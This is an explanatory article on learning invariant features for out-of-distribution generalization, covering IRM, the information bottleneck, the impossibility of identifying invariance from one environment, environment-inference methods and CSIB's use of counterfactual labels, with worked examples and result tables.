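# Learning invariant features from a single training environment with counterfactual data

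## What are invariant features, and why do methods for finding them usually need several environments?

In machine learning, an invariant feature is a part of the input whose relation to the label (the answer a model should give) stays the same wherever the data come from, usually because the feature causes the label. A spurious feature also predicts the label in the training data, but that relation can change or vanish elsewhere. Ordinary training uses any feature that predicts the label, so a model can score very well under the training conditions and fail under others. Invariant learning methods try to base predictions only on invariant features. Most do this by comparing data from several environments, or sets of conditions. A smaller group of researchers studies whether one environment could be enough if the training data also included counterfactual examples, which are cases altered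 in one respect and otherwise unchanged.

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) about a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cow pictures were taken in green pastures and most of the camel pictures in deserts. A neural network trained on them reaches a low training error but fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because it learned to call green landscapes cows and beige landscapes camels. The animal's shape is the invariant feature here, and the background is the spurious one.

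Including a few pictures of cows on beaches in the training set may not stop a network from relying on the background. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes a network that classifies most of its training pictures by their background and memorizes the labels of the exceptions. Its training error falls to zero, but it still misclassifies new pictures of cows on beaches.

### Environments, interventions and counterfactuals

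An environment is a set of conditions under which people gather data, such as a particular country, hospital or year. Many papers call this a "domain". Each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution $P(X^e, Y^e)$ of inputs and labels. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means predicting well in environments whose distribution differs from the training distribution.

If environments had nothing in common, data from one would be no help in another. The theory therefore assumes a shared causal mechanism and writes it down as a structural causal model (SCM), also known as a structural equation model. An SCM is a set of equations, one for each variable, and each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and an independent noise term. Arjovsky and colleagues use a small one:

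$$X_1 \leftarrow N_1, \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N_2$$

The noise terms $N_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are Gaussian with mean 0. $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, and $N_2$ has variance 1. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. Suppose an experimenter sets $X_1$ to 0 in every case. Noise still enters the other two equations, so $Y$ has a distribution across the population, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$.

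A counterfactual concerns one particular case. Suppose that in one case $X_1 = 2$, $Y = 3$ and $X_2 = 2.5$. The equations imply that its noise terms were $N_Y = 1$ and $N_2 = -0.5$. To find what $Y$ would have been if $X_1$ had been 0, we keep the noise, change $X_1$, and recompute: $Y = 0 + 1 = 1$, and $X_2 = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The counterfactual gives the single value 1 for $Y$, rather than the spread of values around 0 that the intervention gave, because it keeps the noise from this case. If $X_2$ had been 10 in the original case, $Y$ would still have been 3, since $X_2$ does not appear in the equation for $Y$. These calculations require the equations, because a table of the three variables would not be enough to determine which quantities to hold fixed.

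The theory also describes environments in terms of interventions. Each permitted intervention produces a distribution, which counts as an environment. For example, photographing cows on a beach amounts to replacing the equation for the background without changing whatever makes people call the animal a cow.

### The worst-case goal

Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its average loss there. The usual formal goal of OOD generalization is to make the largest of these risks as small as possible:

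$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}} R^e(f)$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$ is the set of environments in which the predictor has to work. A cow detector that does well on ninety-nine farms and fails on the one beach has a low average risk and a high worst-case risk.

No classifier can do well in every conceivable environment. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues point out in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that for any classifier, there is a conceivable environment in which every label is the opposite of its output. The theory therefore allows only certain interventions. In *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Deng and Jia (2022) require that an intervention keep the causal graph free of cycles and not change how the label depends on the invariant features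 or how the invariant and spurious features combine into the observed input. The distributions of the features, and the correlation between invariant and spurious ones, can change.

Definitions of invariant features vary slightly between authors. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, note that the literature has no single definition and choose the direct causes of the label, because the probability of the label given its direct causes stays the same under any intervention that doesn't change the label's own equation. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, caution that a variable downstream of the label, such as a later readout in a biological system, may have a stable association with the label in all the available data without being part of the mechanism that produces the label.

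### The invariance principle and IRM

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training, which pools the data and minimizes the average error. Its weakness is easy to see in the three-variable model. Here are the least-squares coefficients for predicting $Y$ in two environments that differ only in $\sigma^2$.

| Predictors used | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
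| $X_2$ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ together | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the first row does not change, but nothing in the ERM objective favors it. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the regression on $X_1$ alone has a mean squared error of 10, and the regression on both variables has an error of about 0.91, because $X_2$ is a nearly noiseless copy of $Y$. ERM therefore puts most of its weight on $X_2$. If an intervention then sets $X_2$ to one million, the prediction from both variables is off by hundreds of thousands, while the error of the prediction from $X_1$ stays the same.

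To turn this observation into a training method, Arjovsky and colleagues split the predictor into two parts, $f = w \circ \Phi$. The feature extractor $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and the classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Their invariance principle is to look for features on which the same classifier is the best one in every environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) states this as an optimization problem over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$:

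$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every training environment } e$$

The method considers only pairs of extractor and classifier for which no other classifier on the same features would predict better in any single environment. Among these pairs, it chooses the one with the lowest total error. Both the constraint and the error minimization are necessary. In the three-variable example, an extractor that discards everything satisfies the constraint, since the best constant guess is 0 in both environments, but it predicts almost nothing.

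For the usual loss functions, and with no restriction on the form of $w$, the constraint means that once the features are known, also knowing which environment an example came from does not help predict its label. Lopez-Paz writes this as $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$, where $E$ is the environment.

The constraint is hard to enforce directly because checking it requires solving a separate optimization problem for each environment inside the main one. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty. It fixes the classifier at the number 1 and measures how steeply the risk in each environment changes when the model's output is rescaled slightly. If the slope is zero in every environment, rescaling the output would not lower the risk in any of them. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM.

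### Differences between environments as evidence

IRM needs to know which environment each example came from, because it relies on differences between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine that 80% of cow pictures from one country show green pastures, against 90% from another. Cows and grass are strongly linked in both datasets, so IRM has to compare the two to find that the strength of the link varies and discard it for that reason.

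The common practice of shuffling data often destroys this evidence. The handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions. MNIST, a popular benchmark derived from that collection, shuffles the digits so that its training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers. This makes the test easier but removes the information about what is stable from one writer to the next.

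Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built to test IRM, deliberately includes evidence of which feature is invariant. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time. They then tinted each image red or green so that colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% at test time. A model trained to minimise training error should therefore use colour, and will do worse than random guessing at test time. The only evidence in the training data that colour is unreliable is that its agreement with the label differs between the two environments, while shape's stays at 75%.

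| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy is about 17 points lower in training and about 50 points higher at test. It comes close to matching a model trained without colour, but its test accuracy varied more from run to run than that of the other two trained models.

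Two environments were enough here, but proven guarantees can require more. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments when the number of sufficiently different training environments grows in proportion to the input dimension. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models. Zhang and colleagues study when the set of invariant predictors is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Each of their sufficient conditions requires at least two environments that differ in a particular way. Under one condition, wrongly adding spurious predictors to the set must introduce an association whose strength changes between environments.

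The results on colour MNIST did not carry over well to harder tasks. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, now writes that the evidence for IRM as a better alternative to ERM "was limited". He gives two reasons: a label supplies only a few bits of information about which mechanism a model has used, and the optimization problem is so hard that people use approximations such as IRMv1. Related methods have had similar trouble. The DomainBed benchmark ran 14 algorithms on seven image datasets under one protocol and, according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), showed that most earlier gains had come from inconsistent evaluation. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, note that training objectives built on the same principle can behave very differently, and that these differences are hard to predict from the formulas, so choosing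 an objective is largely trial and error.

Lopez-Paz still defends the principle. The main objection he considers is that a model trained on enough data would need no special principle, because the data would include every correlation in every environment. He replies that the world keeps producing new environments.

### What happens with only one environment

If all the training data come from a single environment $e$, the sum in the IRM objective has one term, and the constraint has to hold only in $e$. Let $(w^*, \Phi^*)$ be any solution of ordinary training, meaning a pair with the lowest possible risk $R^e$. No other classifier on $\Phi^*$ can do better than $w^*$ in $e$, because that would give a pair with even lower risk. The solution therefore satisfies the IRM constraint automatically.

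IRM and ERM therefore have the same solutions. IRM searches a subset of the pairs that ERM searches, and that subset contains every ERM solution, so the pairs with the lowest risk are the same for both. The statistical form of the constraint doesn't narrow the solutions either, because when there is only one environment, knowing which environment an example came from is never informative, whatever the features are.

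When IRM is trained on only the second environment of colour MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and shape 75%. The best classifier given colour is "red means 1", with an error of 10%, and the corresponding rule for shape has an error of 25%. Both satisfy the constraint because each is optimal for its feature in the only training environment, so IRM picks colour for its lower error.

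Splitting the dataset in two at random does not help, because both halves follow the same distribution and a classifier that is optimal for one is optimal for the other, apart from sampling error. Splitting by a chosen variable can create real differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it may also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the method is meant to find.

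### The information bottleneck

A method that has only one environment needs some other ground for preferring one set of features to another. One candidate is economy. The information bottleneck (IB) is a preference for features that carry as little information about the input as accurate prediction allows. The standard measure of that information is the mutual information $I(X; \Phi(X))$, the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the input. Deng and Jia spell out why this simplifies:

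$$I(X; \Phi(X)) = H(\Phi(X)) - H(\Phi(X) \mid X) = H(\Phi(X))$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is. The second term of the middle expression is zero because the extractor is a fixed function, so the input fully determines the features. Compressing the features therefore means lowering their entropy.

Ahuja and colleagues added this preference to IRM because in many classification tasks the invariance constraint still allows classifiers that use spurious features, even with unlimited environments. Their example has two features that are each 0 or 1. The label equals the invariant feature, and the spurious feature matches it most of the time, more often in some environments than in others. A classifier that adds the two features with weights 1 and 0.5 and predicts 1 when the total is at least 0.75 makes no mistakes in any training environment. It therefore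 satisfies the IRM constraint, as does a classifier that ignores the spurious feature. But if the spurious feature is the strength of a tint, and a new environment contains a tint of strength 2, an example with label 0 has a total of 1 and the classifier wrongly predicts 1.

If the spurious feature agrees with the invariant one 90% of the time, the weighted total of a classifier that uses both features takes four values and has an entropy of about 1.47 bits. If the spurious weight is zero, the total takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit, so the bottleneck selects the classifier that ignores the spurious feature.

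The combined method, IB-IRM, minimizes the entropy of the features while keeping the average risk below a threshold $r$ and satisfying the IRM constraint.

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} H(\Phi(X^e)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le r, \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } v \text{ and } e$$

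Without its second requirement, the method becomes IB-ERM. In a single environment, the two methods select the same features, because replacing the classifier with the best one for the given features cannot raise the risk and does not change the entropy.

Unlike the invariance constraint, the preference for low entropy can still help select features when there is only one environment. In the two-feature example, it selects the right feature without comparing environments. But a low-entropy feature isn't necessarily stable. In the second colour MNIST environment, colour is a single bit that predicts the label 90% of the time. No feature with lower entropy predicts it as well, and the digit's shape is too inaccurate to meet the 10% risk threshold. Deng and Jia give further cases in which IB-IRM prefers the spurious feature even with two environments. Lin and colleagues prove that, without further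 assumptions, invariant features cannot be identified from input-label pairs with no record of their environments.

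## Why can one dataset not show which features are invariant?

Lin and colleagues introduce their impossibility result with an example small enough to check by hand. Each data point has a binary label $Y$ and two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The example is a simplified colour MNIST, where $X_1$ is the digit's shape and $X_2$ is its colour. Half of the data come from one environment and half from another, but nobody recorded which environment each point came from.

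### Two processes that produce the same data

Two different processes could have produced these data. In the shape-driven process, shape ($X_1$) is a fair coin flip and causes the label ($Y$), which copies it with probability 0.75. Colour then copies the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2, so shape is invariant and colour is spurious.

In the colour-driven process, $X_2$ is the coin flip, and $Y$ copies it with probability 0.85. Shape copies $Y$ with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2. Now colour is invariant and shape is spurious.

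In both processes, shape and colour are independent once the label is known. The share of examples in which both features match the label is therefore the product of the share in which shape matches and the share in which colour matches. In environment 1 of the shape-driven process, for example, this is $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. The other shares are calculated the same way, and the pooled columns are averages over the two environments.

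| Features that match the label | Shape-driven, env. 1 | Shape-driven, env. 2 | Shape-driven, pooled | Colour-driven, env. 1 | Colour-driven, env. 2 | Colour-driven, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.600 | 0.675 | **0.6375** | 0.680 | 0.595 | **0.6375** |
| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | **0.1125** | 0.120 | 0.105 | **0.1125** |
| Colour only | 0.200 | 0.225 | **0.2125** | 0.170 | 0.255 | **0.2125** |
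| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | **0.0375** | 0.030 | 0.045 | **0.0375** |

Someone who could see the separate environments could find the invariant feature by comparing them, as IRM does. But a dataset without environment labels contains only the pooled columns, which are identical.

More data does not help distinguish the two processes, because any sample from the pooled distribution is equally probable under both. A larger sample only gives more precise estimates of the same four shares. Someone who thought the shape-driven process was twice as likely before seeing the data should still think so after seeing a million examples.

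The same problem arises when the data come from only one environment. An environment in which colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape matches it 75% of the time has the same distribution as the pooled data, and both causal explanations fit it.

Suppose that in a new environment the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. If the process is shape-driven, a model that follows shape will be right 75% of the time, and a model that follows colour will be right 10% of the time. If the process is colour-driven, the model that follows shape will be right 10% of the time, and the model that follows colour will be right 85% of the time. The training data are the same in both cases, so a learning algorithm has no basis for following shape in one and colour in the other.

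### The general theorem

The example generalizes. Lin and colleagues prove that for any joint distribution of inputs and labels produced by some invariant and spurious features, another process produces the same distribution with a different set of invariant features. At least one feature in that set was spurious in the original process.

The proof swaps the roles of the features. Call the invariant feature $X_v$ and the spurious features $X_s$. The new process has three steps:

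1. Draw $X_s$ from its own distribution and treat it as the cause.
2. Draw the label from $P(Y \mid X_s)$. An equation with a noise term can always do this. In the binary example, if the colour is 1, the label is 1 in 85% of cases, so the equation can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and set $Y = 0$ if the number is at most 0.15 and $Y = 1$ otherwise.
3. Draw $X_v$ from $P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$ and treat it as an effect.

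By the chain rule of probability, the result is the original distribution:

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y)$$

If there are several invariant features, the proof demotes one of them and keeps the others as causes alongside $X_s$.

The theorem guarantees that a rival process exists, but it may be implausible. For the cow photographs, green pasture would cause people to write "cow", and that label would then cause the animal's shape. Anyone who knows how people label photographs would reject this, but that knowledge does not come from the dataset.

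*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) finds the same problem in classifying graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. Suppose each graph contains an invariant part that disagrees with the label 20% of the time, and a spurious part that disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in another. When the two environments are mixed equally, both parts disagree with the label 20% of the time, so nothing in the data shows which part is invariant.

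Chen and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the same part, invariant or spurious, correlates more strongly with the label in every environment. They write that this assumption also resolves the example of Lin and colleagues, but it does not seem to. Colour predicts the label better than shape in all four environments in the table above, so both processes satisfy the assumption yet still produce the same pooled data.

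### Colour MNIST and its mirror image

To test the argument on trained networks, Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR, a version of colour MNIST that swaps the roles of colour and shape. Its labels depend on colour, which matches them 85% of the time in every environment. The digit's shape matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% at test time. When the two training environments are pooled, the relation between shape, colour and label is the same as in colour MNIST.

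| Method | Has environment labels? | Colour MNIST, test accuracy | MCOLOR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

No method without environment labels does well on both tests, except the benchmark in the last row, whose designers specified which feature to use. ERM relies on colour in both datasets, so it fails on colour MNIST and succeeds on MCOLOR. Only IRM switches features between the datasets, because it has the environment labels.

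Environment labels are less useful when the environments are similar. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a separation parameter $\gamma$ to measure how much environments differ. For one class of problems, they find that the number of examples needed to recover the invariant features grows as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving the separation quadruples the number needed. They also construct problems in which an exhaustive search would find the invariant features from a moderate amount of data, but no fast algorithm can if a standard kind of hardness assumption holds.

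Invariance across labelled environments does not always identify the causes of the label either. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, a set of features can pass the invariance test even if it omits some causes of the label or includes some of its effects.

### How environment inference chooses a feature

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) introduced EIIL, a method that tries to reconstruct the missing environment labels. EIIL trains an ordinary model, uses that model's behaviour to divide the training examples into groups, and then runs an invariant learning method on the groups. The division is meant to reveal as much instability as possible.

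A simplified version of EIIL on the binary example explains both of its scores. The ordinary model follows colour, which is the better predictor, and classifies 85% of the examples correctly. The simplified version puts these examples in one group and the misclassified 15% in another. Colour matches the label in every example of the first group and none of the second, so it looks completely unstable. Shape matches the label in 75% of each group ($0.6375/0.85$ and $0.1125/0.15$), so it looks perfectly invariant.

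This calculation uses only the pooled shares, so it gives the same answer for both processes, which is right for colour MNIST and wrong for MCOLOR. If the ordinary model had followed shape, the same procedure would have made colour look invariant, with a match of 85% in both groups. The procedure therefore amounts to a guess that whatever an ordinary model relies on is spurious.

The guess can reduce accuracy when the invariant feature predicts the label better than the spurious one does. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues used a spurious feature that matched the label about 85% of the time on average, with the rate changing over time. When the invariant feature matched the label 80% of the time, EIIL raised average test accuracy from 59.7% with ERM to 64.9%. When the invariant feature matched it 90% of the time, EIIL lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 38.4%. Lin and colleagues suggest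 that the ordinary model may have learned the invariant feature as well as the spurious one.

Other methods rely on similar guesses. LfF assumes that spurious features are easier to learn, so it focuses on the examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. Heterogeneous risk minimization looks for clusters in the data and assumes that spurious features differ more between clusters than invariant ones do.

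Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this in *Discovering Environments with XRM*. Their method, XRM, trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When a network confidently misclassifies an example it did not train on, XRM often replaces the example's label with that prediction. This pushes both networks towards whatever is easiest to learn. After training, the examples whose original labels either network still gets wrong form one environment, and the rest form the other.

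They tested XRM on four versions of colour MNIST, which vary both which feature is invariant and which one predicts the label better.

| Invariant feature (match with label) | Spurious feature (average match in training) | ERM | XRM | Best possible invariant model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (75%) | Colour (85%) | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape (85%) | Colour (75%) | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour (75%) | Shape (85%) | 75% | 40% | 75% |
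| Colour (85%) | Shape (75%) | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM does better than ERM whenever shape is invariant and worse whenever colour is, regardless of which feature predicts better, because networks learn colour faster than shape. The top and bottom rows have the same pooled training data, as do the two middle rows. As Pezeshki and colleagues say, a user cannot tell from the training data alone whether to choose ERM or XRM.

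The guess behind XRM is often good. On four common benchmarks of photographs and text, XRM reached an average worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group of examples the model handles worst) of 80.4%, about the same as with environments that people had labelled. In these benchmarks, the spurious feature tends to be an easy shortcut, such as water behind a waterbird.

Tuning a method can also rely on knowledge of the environments. Many of XRM's predecessors must stop training when the model has learned only the spurious feature, and their users find that moment using validation data with environment labels. One such method, Just Train Twice, averages 76.2% worst-group accuracy on the same benchmarks with those labels and 58.9% without them.

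### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods are claimed to learn invariant features without environment labels, but they too depend on assumptions about the spurious feature. Li and Xie (2025) make the strongest claim in *Feature Matching Intervention*, which uses a single training environment. They train an ordinary model, then select a subset of the data in which both true labels are equally common for each of the model's predictions. A new model trained on this subset gains nothing from using the feature that the original model used.

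In the binary example, colour is useless for predicting the label within the subset and shape is 75% accurate, whichever feature caused the label. Li and Xie acknowledge that they must assume the original model relies on the spurious feature. They offer a test of this assumption, but it needs some extra information about the environment.

*Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* (Le, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) infers environments from the internal representations of an ordinary model. Its preliminary evidence comes from colour MNIST, where the feature such a model tends to rely on is spurious by design. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) infers environments with K-means clustering. Clustering can help only if the clusters differ in their spurious features and not in how their invariant features relate to the label.

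Other work spells out how strong the spurious feature must be. The method in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) separates the majority of examples, which follow the spurious correlation, from the minority that go against it, but the separation works only if the spurious feature is strong enough. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives an explicit condition for its theory:

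$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

Here $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious feature and the "core" feature in the input, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious attribute matches the label. If $\alpha = 0.85$, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.4 times as strong as the core one. A user who doesn't know which feature is spurious cannot check whether this condition holds.

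Inferred groups may be inaccurate even when the assumption is sound. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines SpRAy, a tool that groups examples by which parts of the input a model appears to use. Its group labels were much less accurate on complex datasets than on a simple one with squares. The study suggests that the few minority examples may have been too varied to form a recognizable group.

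### Auxiliary variables

Lin and colleagues propose adding information that does not come from the inputs and labels. Their method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function $\rho(Z)$ assigns examples to $K$ environments, and the method trains it against the feature extractor:

$$\min_{w,\,\Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\; R(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w \circ \Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w_k \circ \Phi) \right]$$

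$R$ is the average loss on all the data, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the part of it that comes from inferred environment $k$. Each bracket measures how much a classifier $w_k$ fitted to environment $k$ would improve on the shared classifier $w$. The maximization searches for the division of the data that makes this improvement largest, and the minimization searches for features on which no division yields much improvement.

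This finds the invariant features only if $Z$ meets two conditions, where $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the quantities after the bar are known:

- **Invariance is preserved.** For every function $\rho$, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. Once the invariant features are known, the auxiliary variable says nothing more about the label.
- **Spurious features are distinguishable.** For every spurious feature, some $\rho$ divides the data so that knowing the environment improves predictions from that feature by at least a fixed amount.

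Given some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient and that the method can fail if either is violated. $Z$ cannot be a cause or effect of the label, because it would then carry extra information about the label. It also cannot be the label itself or an example's row number. A function of the row number could sort examples by whether shape happened to match the label, which would make shape look unstable even if it is invariant. EIIL has this problem because it assigns each example to an environment individually.

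In the experiment with the changing spurious feature, Lin and colleagues gave ZIN the time of each example. ZIN reached 87.5% in the case where EIIL reached 38.4%, and IRM with the true environments reached 87.6%. They also trained models to recognize smiles in a dataset of celebrity photographs where smiling correlated with gender. ZIN did not receive the gender labels, but it could use other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore eyeglasses. In the worst test environment, ERM's accuracy was 47.6%. ZIN's accuracy was the same with one annotation, but rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven.

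Choosing the auxiliary variable $Z$ takes some causal knowledge. In classifying land cover from satellite data, location worked better than climate (66.1% against 62.5% in unseen regions). Lin and colleagues explain that climate itself helps predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIVA, a method that tries to find a suitable variable automatically. TIVA searches the input for a part that is independent of the label but related to the spurious features. Independence from the label can be tested on the data. If every independence in the data reflects the structure of the causal graph, such a part cannot be an effect of the label, and the first ZIN condition follows. The binary example has no third feature that could serve as this variable, so TIVA is consistent with the impossibility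 theorem.

### Simplicity

A preference for simple rules is another way to choose between explanations that fit equally well. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a classifier trained on cat and dog photographs in which the top-left pixel is always red. The data fit both the rule "answer cat or dog correctly" and the rule "answer correctly if the pixel is red and wrongly if it is yellow". They prefer the rule that depends on fewer features, and prove that such rules keep working in a new environment if the features used by the learned rule and the true rule have roughly the same joint distribution there as in training.

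This resolves the red pixel example but not the binary example, where the shape rule and the colour rule each depend on one feature. The requirement of similar distributions is not met there either, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are equal in 67.5% of the pooled training examples but in only 30% of examples when colour matches the label just 10% of the time.

Simplicity can also be a reason to distrust a feature. Methods such as XRM treat the easiest feature to learn as the suspect one. The order in which a network learns features may also depend on more than the features themselves. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) models learning as data compression and finds that the preferred feature depends on the amount of training data.

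### Counterfactual answers

A counterfactual question is directly about the mechanism. For an example in the binary dataset whose shape, colour and label are all 1, one such question is whether the label would change if only the colour, $X_2$, changed to 0.

In the shape-driven process, changing the colour would leave the label at 1, because colour does not appear in the equation for the label. In the colour-driven process, the label would change, because it copied the colour in this case and, with the same noise, would have copied the new colour too.

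The result is the same whichever example is chosen. If noise had made the label the opposite of the colour, the colour-driven process would keep it the opposite after the colour is changed, so the label would still flip. The label therefore flips for every example from the colour-driven process and for none from the shape-driven one. One correct answer about whether the label would flip is enough to tell the two processes apart, which even a million ordinary examples cannot do.

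In practice, it may be impossible to keep the noise the same. Suppose someone recolours an example and runs the labelling process again with new noise. The new label will differ from the old one 37.5% of the time if the process is shape-driven ($2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25$) and 74.5% if it is colour-driven ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$). One relabelled example is no longer enough to tell the two processes apart, but a few dozen usually are.

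The answers must come from the process that produces the labels, or from someone who understands it. If researchers showed people a picture from MCOLOR and asked whether a different colour would change its label, most people would probably assume that the labels describe digits and say no. A different colour would in fact change the label, so training on their answers would teach a model to rely on shape. People do know what the labels mean for photographs of cows, and Deng and Jia's CSIB gets this kind of knowledge from its counterfactual labels.

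## How does CSIB use counterfactual labels to find invariant features?

CSIB first fits a classifier with IB-ERM, which looks for the lowest-entropy features that predict the label well enough. It then makes two copies of one training example, pushes the features the classifier uses to opposite extremes, and requests the correct label for each copy. If the two labels agree, those features have no effect on the label, so CSIB deletes them from the data and fits again. Deng and Jia prove that for a certain family of linear problems, this procedure ends with a classifier based only on invariant features, even when all the training data come from one environment.

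### The linear model

Deng and Jia build on a model from Ahuja and colleagues. Each example has two groups of hidden features, the invariant ones $Z_v$ and the spurious ones $Z_s$. Two equations produce the label and the input:

$$Y \leftarrow \mathbb{1}[\,w^* \cdot Z_v \ge 0\,] \oplus N, \qquad X \leftarrow S\,(Z_v, Z_s)$$

The vector $w^*$ defines a hyperplane that divides the space of invariant features in two, and the bracketed test gives 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The label noise $N$ equals 1 with probability $q < 1/2$, and $\oplus$ means that the label flips when $N = 1$. The matrix $S$ mixes both groups of features into the input $X$. If $S$ is the identity matrix, each entry of the input is one feature. Otherwise an entry can depend on several features, as a pixel does. The labelling rule, the noise rate and the mixing matrix are the same in every environment.

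Ahuja and colleagues call invariant features "fully informative" when the rest of the input adds no information about the label. They think most datasets labelled by people have such features, since a person labelling a digit, for example, looks at its shape and ignores its colour. An exception is a photograph so blurred that the labeller guesses the object from the background.

Deng and Jia consider three ways the spurious features can come to predict the label. In the table, $A$ is a matrix and $W$, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are noise terms.

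| Type of spurious correlation | Equation | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy | $Z_s \leftarrow A Z_v + W$ | A photographer looks at the animal and then picks a background to suit it |
| Noisy source | $Z_v \leftarrow A Z_s + W$ | A photographer picks a place, and the place determines which animals turn up |
| Label-driven | $Z_s \leftarrow W_1 Y + W_0 (1 - Y)$ | An archivist stamps a mark on every picture filed under "cow" |

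In all three cases, the label would stay the same if someone changed the spurious features of a finished example and left its invariant features alone.

### When low entropy favours the wrong feature

The information bottleneck was designed for spurious features that are noisy copies of the invariant feature, and it handles them well. Suppose the invariant feature is 2 or −2, and the spurious feature is that value plus 1 or −1 at random, giving −3, −1, 1 or 3. The sign of the spurious feature then always matches the label, so either feature alone gives a perfect classifier on the training data. But the invariant feature has an entropy of 1 bit, while the spurious feature has 2 bits because the random noise adds a bit. The bottleneck therefore selects the invariant feature.

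Ahuja and colleagues prove that IB-ERM and IB-IRM succeed under correlations of this type, while ERM and IRM can fail once the spurious feature takes values outside its training range. In their synthetic classification test with fully informative invariant features and three training environments, ERM got 42% of the test cases wrong and IRM 45%, while IB-ERM and IB-IRM made almost no errors.

But the bottleneck objective selects whichever accurate feature is less noisy, regardless of whether it is causal. Under the other two types of correlation, that can be the spurious feature. Deng and Jia's Theorem 2 states that if the spurious features separate the classes in training and have lower entropy than the invariant features, then a classifier that uses only the spurious features is an optimal solution for ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM.

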